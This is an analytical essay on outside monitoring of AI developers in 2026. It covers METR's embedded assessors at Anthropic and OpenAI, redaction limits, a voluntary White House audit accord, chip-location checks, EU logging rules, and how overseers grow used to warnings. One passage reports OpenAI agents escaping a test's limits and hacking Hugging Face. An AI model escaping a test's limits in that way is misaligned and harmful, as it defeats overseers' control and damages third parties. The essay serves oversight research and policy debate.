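In 2026, some AI companies that read their users' chats began letting outsiders read company records. These companies are rich and have lawyers, and the public stands to gain from monitoring them. Citizens often object to a new monitoring measure and then calm down once it is in force, but companies have less reason to follow this pattern. They can negotiate weak terms at the start, and inspectors may later get used to what they find.

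### How companies respond to monitoring

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulations by who pays and who benefits. When a few firms pay and everybody else benefits a little, he expected the firms to fight hard and the public to take little notice. Such rules therefore tend to pass only when a campaigner or a scandal rouses the public. If inspections cost each of six AI developers $50 million a year and were worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people, the public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $300 million. Yet each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbying against the inspections, while hardly anyone would take an afternoon to write to Congress over $5.

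Companies can also bargain before a measure starts. In late May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an executive order giving the government 90 days' access to advanced models before their release. He delayed it after industry figures objected, among them his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land. The order he signed on 2 June asks for 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The AI industry got the review period cut by two-thirds, whereas Stockholm drivers who disliked the congestion charge could only vote on it. In September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking the White House to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews.

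A company can refuse a voluntary inspection too. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Companies also hire people with experience inside government. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Chi Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

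Some developers ask for inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. A company that fears its rivals will cut corners has good reason to want this, because an outsider could confirm that everyone is keeping to the same limits. Volunteering also makes the company look responsible. But the company's support may be strongest at the start, before the inspectors have found anything embarrassing. That would be the opposite of Stockholm, where support for the congestion charge was lowest just before it began.

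### What the public wants

In polling published in December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89% of Britons backed an independent regulator for AI. Britain had no such body at the time, and existing regulators dealt with AI in their own fields. Demand for rules does not seem to be fading as people get used to AI. In surveys the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022 to 72% in 2024. In the United States, the Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

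These questions are easy to say yes to because they concern a burden on somebody else and don't mention the cost of a regulator or any delay to useful products. They also don't measure how much people care. Someone could be among the 89% and never find out whether Parliament had created the regulator. A better survey would ask whether people think such a regulator already exists and whether they expect to get one, which would help identify people who want a regulator but are resigned to companies always blocking it.

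The public's attention to AI oversight is more likely to change than its opinion of it. If an inspector's reports get shorter every year, few people will notice, because the change is less visible than the removal of a street camera.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has worked with developers for years, and the terms of that work have improved. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a larger pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

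METR then reviewed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August on the risks of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only Anthropic's internal version, and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic described a new arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in its offices as embedded assessors. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

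Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the average from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI doing research caused most of this speed-up.

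Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report let METR compare it with the public one. In August the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. Readers of the public report alone could not tell how close to two the company thought it was. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

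But METR could publish its conclusions more freely than the evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It had redacted nothing from the earlier review, when it still had a veto. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read one document, whereas the embedded staff had seen far more that a competitor would want. An inspector who sees more will usually have to leave out more, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of a company's openness. METR can disclose that Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

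A committee of British MPs then tried to see the redacted parts. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, and Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in private.

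Byrne's argument is strong because members of the American privacy board read classified files on the same basis. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that one leaked page could help its rivals permanently. As a compromise, two or three MPs could read the report in Anthropic's office without taking a copy.

On Bovens's definition of accountability, this arrangement includes explanation, questioning and judgment, but not consequences. METR can't impose any, and the MPs, who might persuade Parliament to legislate, can't see the evidence. METR's criticism has still had some effect, though getting a company to rewrite a document is easier than getting it to delay a model. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, and said it expected the company to change the public version.

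### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

OpenAI followed in mid-November with an announcement titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Until then, outside testing at OpenAI had mostly meant giving specialists early versions of a model so that they could test particular abilities before its release.

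Even a short delay in publishing an assessment can matter when companies release models quickly. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months, and an assessor needs six weeks to examine one. If the company then asks for publication to be delayed by a month, the report appears less than three weeks before the next model is released. Such a request is weaker than a veto, but an assessor who depends on the company for access may find it hard to refuse.

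The American government's arrangement is broader and vaguer. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. By 31 January each will have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

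The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still have met the hiring deadline. Section 702 lapsed when Congress missed its deadline, but a company that misses a date under the accord faces no automatic consequence.

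The table compares who controls what the public learns.

| Arrangement | Who writes the findings | What the company may remove | Can the company block or delay them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review under Anthropic's earlier terms | METR | Any part | Yes, by veto |
| METR staff inside Anthropic since October | METR | Non-public information, though METR may disclose the redactions | No veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each assessor | Confidential information | It can ask for a delay |
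| Auditors under the White House accord | The announced dates leave this open | Also open | Also open |

The accord's one possible source of consequences is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence would lead the task force behind the accord. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor monitored its models, the FTC might have a case, but it would have to choose to sue a partner in the government's own scheme.

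### Can an invited inspector be independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes its statement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

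He is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because they are there by law. His point about independence is harder to judge. METR has at least contradicted the impression that Anthropic's public report gave. METR's staff also have something like an employee's access, but Anthropic decides whether they keep it.

The funding of evaluators raises similar doubts. In its October announcement, Anthropic set the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month earlier, it had announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects both firms to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.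 Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Pooling evaluation fees would help because an evaluator's pay would no longer depend on its findings. Suppose six companies each pay $20 million a year into a fund that assigns evaluators to companies by lot. The fund would still pay an evaluator that wrote a harsh report on one company. The companies could still shrink the fund together, so setting the fee by law would be safer than relying on their promise to pay.

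Making evaluators independent wouldn't solve the scientific problem. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the state of the field. A financial auditor compares a company's books with accounting rules that thousands of other auditors also use, whereas an AI evaluator mostly has to give an opinion. If the company has redacted the evidence, outsiders can only decide whether to trust the evaluator.

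### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors learn a lot from the staff around them, so it matters whether staff feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

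The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. A company can't let its staff hand out trade secrets, and some of what the three passed on may have been secret. But employees who hear that three colleagues lost their jobs after an argument over contact with an evaluator may keep quiet even about things they are allowed to say. This chilling effect could occur even if OpenAI didn't intend it.

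A month later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Assessors could count how many employees come to them unprompted each month and publish the number, as a rough measure of how reluctant staff are to speak. If it were 12 a month at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, that would suggest a problem at OpenAI, though its staff might also have less to report. A written list of what employees may tell assessors without asking permission would also help.

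Legal protection would be stronger than a list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Whistleblowers are a form of fire-alarm oversight because they report things outsiders can't see. A system with embedded assessors still needs them, because the person who knows where to look may work for the company.

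### Chips and logs

Governments can also monitor the hardware. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved some there through other countries. To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion also causes delays.

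Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check is least effective against smugglers, who most need checking but have no reason to install it.

Resistance to tracking AI chips comes from the companies and governments that own or sell them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors". There is little reason to expect governments' objections to fade, because their security agencies' job is to stay suspicious. Governments may also suspect function creep, since a chip that reports its location could later report what it is computing. That suspicion is reasonable, and a treaty or contract limiting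 what the chip may transmit would do more to address it than the passage of time.

The European Union has concentrated on records. Its AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that recognise people's faces at a distance, the log must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which images produced a match and who checked the result. An inspector could use such a log to find an officer who had confirmed every match he was shown.

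These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The industry gained time without a repeal, whereas citizens rarely get a measure postponed after a legislature has passed it.

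The logging rules also don't cover everything that matters for overseeing developers, because they apply to a system in a particular use, such as hiring. A log of job applications won't show that a model misbehaved while its developer was testing it. Developers of the most powerful general models have other duties, including reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### When overseers get used to warnings

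Inspectors can stop reacting even while they inspect on schedule, just as the public can stop paying attention. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber O-rings to seal their joints. In Vaughan's account, the engineers' standards shifted like this:

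1. After an early flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They studied the damage and calculated that the seal would still have held with a margin to spare.
3. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again and came back.
4. When worse damage turned up, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original design.

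Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews and wrote down their reasons, and each decision looked sensible compared with the one before it. She also stressed "structural secrecy", meaning that the organisation's divisions and layers of management kept people from seeing the whole pattern.

The reasoning failed because a safe return is weak evidence that the risk is low. Seven earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings in the type of joint that later failed. If the true chance of disaster on such a flight had been one in 20, there would still have been a 70% chance that all seven returned safely (0.95⁷). The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this kind of confidence to Russian roulette. The defectors in China who relaxed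 after several quiet years made the same mistake.

Critics think Vaughan's explanation is too lenient on the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that she emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power. Some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had never got used to the damage. Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo six months before the accident that it could kill people, and on the night before the launch he and his colleagues argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. On this view, the warnings were as strong as ever, and the people who could stop the launch had reasons not to.

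Vaughan could reply that the managers overruled the engineers so easily because years of accepted damage had made their evidence look weak. The pattern seems to have recurred with foam, which often hit the shuttle during launch. NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, and in 2003 one of them destroyed Columbia. The two explanations still call for different remedies. New inspectors will help if the current ones have got used to warnings, but if managers ignore inspectors who are still worried, the inspectors need the power to stop something.

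There is evidence of both problems in bank supervision, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its own supervision. His 2009 report described staff who were reluctant to speak up and supervisors who deferred too much to the banks. These supervisors became too comfortable with the banks even though they had legal authority, which METR doesn't have.

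There is little sign yet that AI evaluators have stopped reacting. METR told the public that a threshold might have been crossed, even though it thought the risk was low. Outsiders reacted too. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a run of incidents. The response to the tenth such incident will be a better test of whether people have grown used to them.

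One warning sign is a threshold that moves after a model crosses it. Suppose a company lets each new model exceed the last accepted risk score by 10%. Each increase looks small, but after ten models the accepted score is 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). Comparing each model with the original threshold as well as with the previous model would reveal the drift. The company may have good reasons to move a threshold, since early ones are partly guesses, but it should give those reasons before it knows which models will benefit.

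Another sign would be safety arguments based on the lack of accidents so far, especially for an accident that might happen only once. Evaluators could also count how many of their findings reappear in the next report with no deadline for fixing them, and they could track disagreement. METR attributed its estimate of Anthropic's speed to most of the staff who had worked on the assessment, so readers could tell that some of them disagreed. If every later report were unanimous, either the science would have improved or the doubters would have left or stopped objecting.

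A more direct check would be to hire a second team with no history at the company to rate the seriousness of old and new evidence, mixed together with the dates removed. If the new team rated this year's incidents as much more serious than the resident team had, but agreed with its ratings of incidents from three years ago, the resident team's standards would probably have loosened. US law already requires the partner who leads a public company's financial audit to step aside after five years, partly to bring in a fresh perspective. Rotation loses some knowledge, and AI has few experienced evaluators to rotate.

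Both checks need someone outside the original team to read the evidence. Anthropic would have to let the second team see material it has so far refused to show a parliamentary committee.
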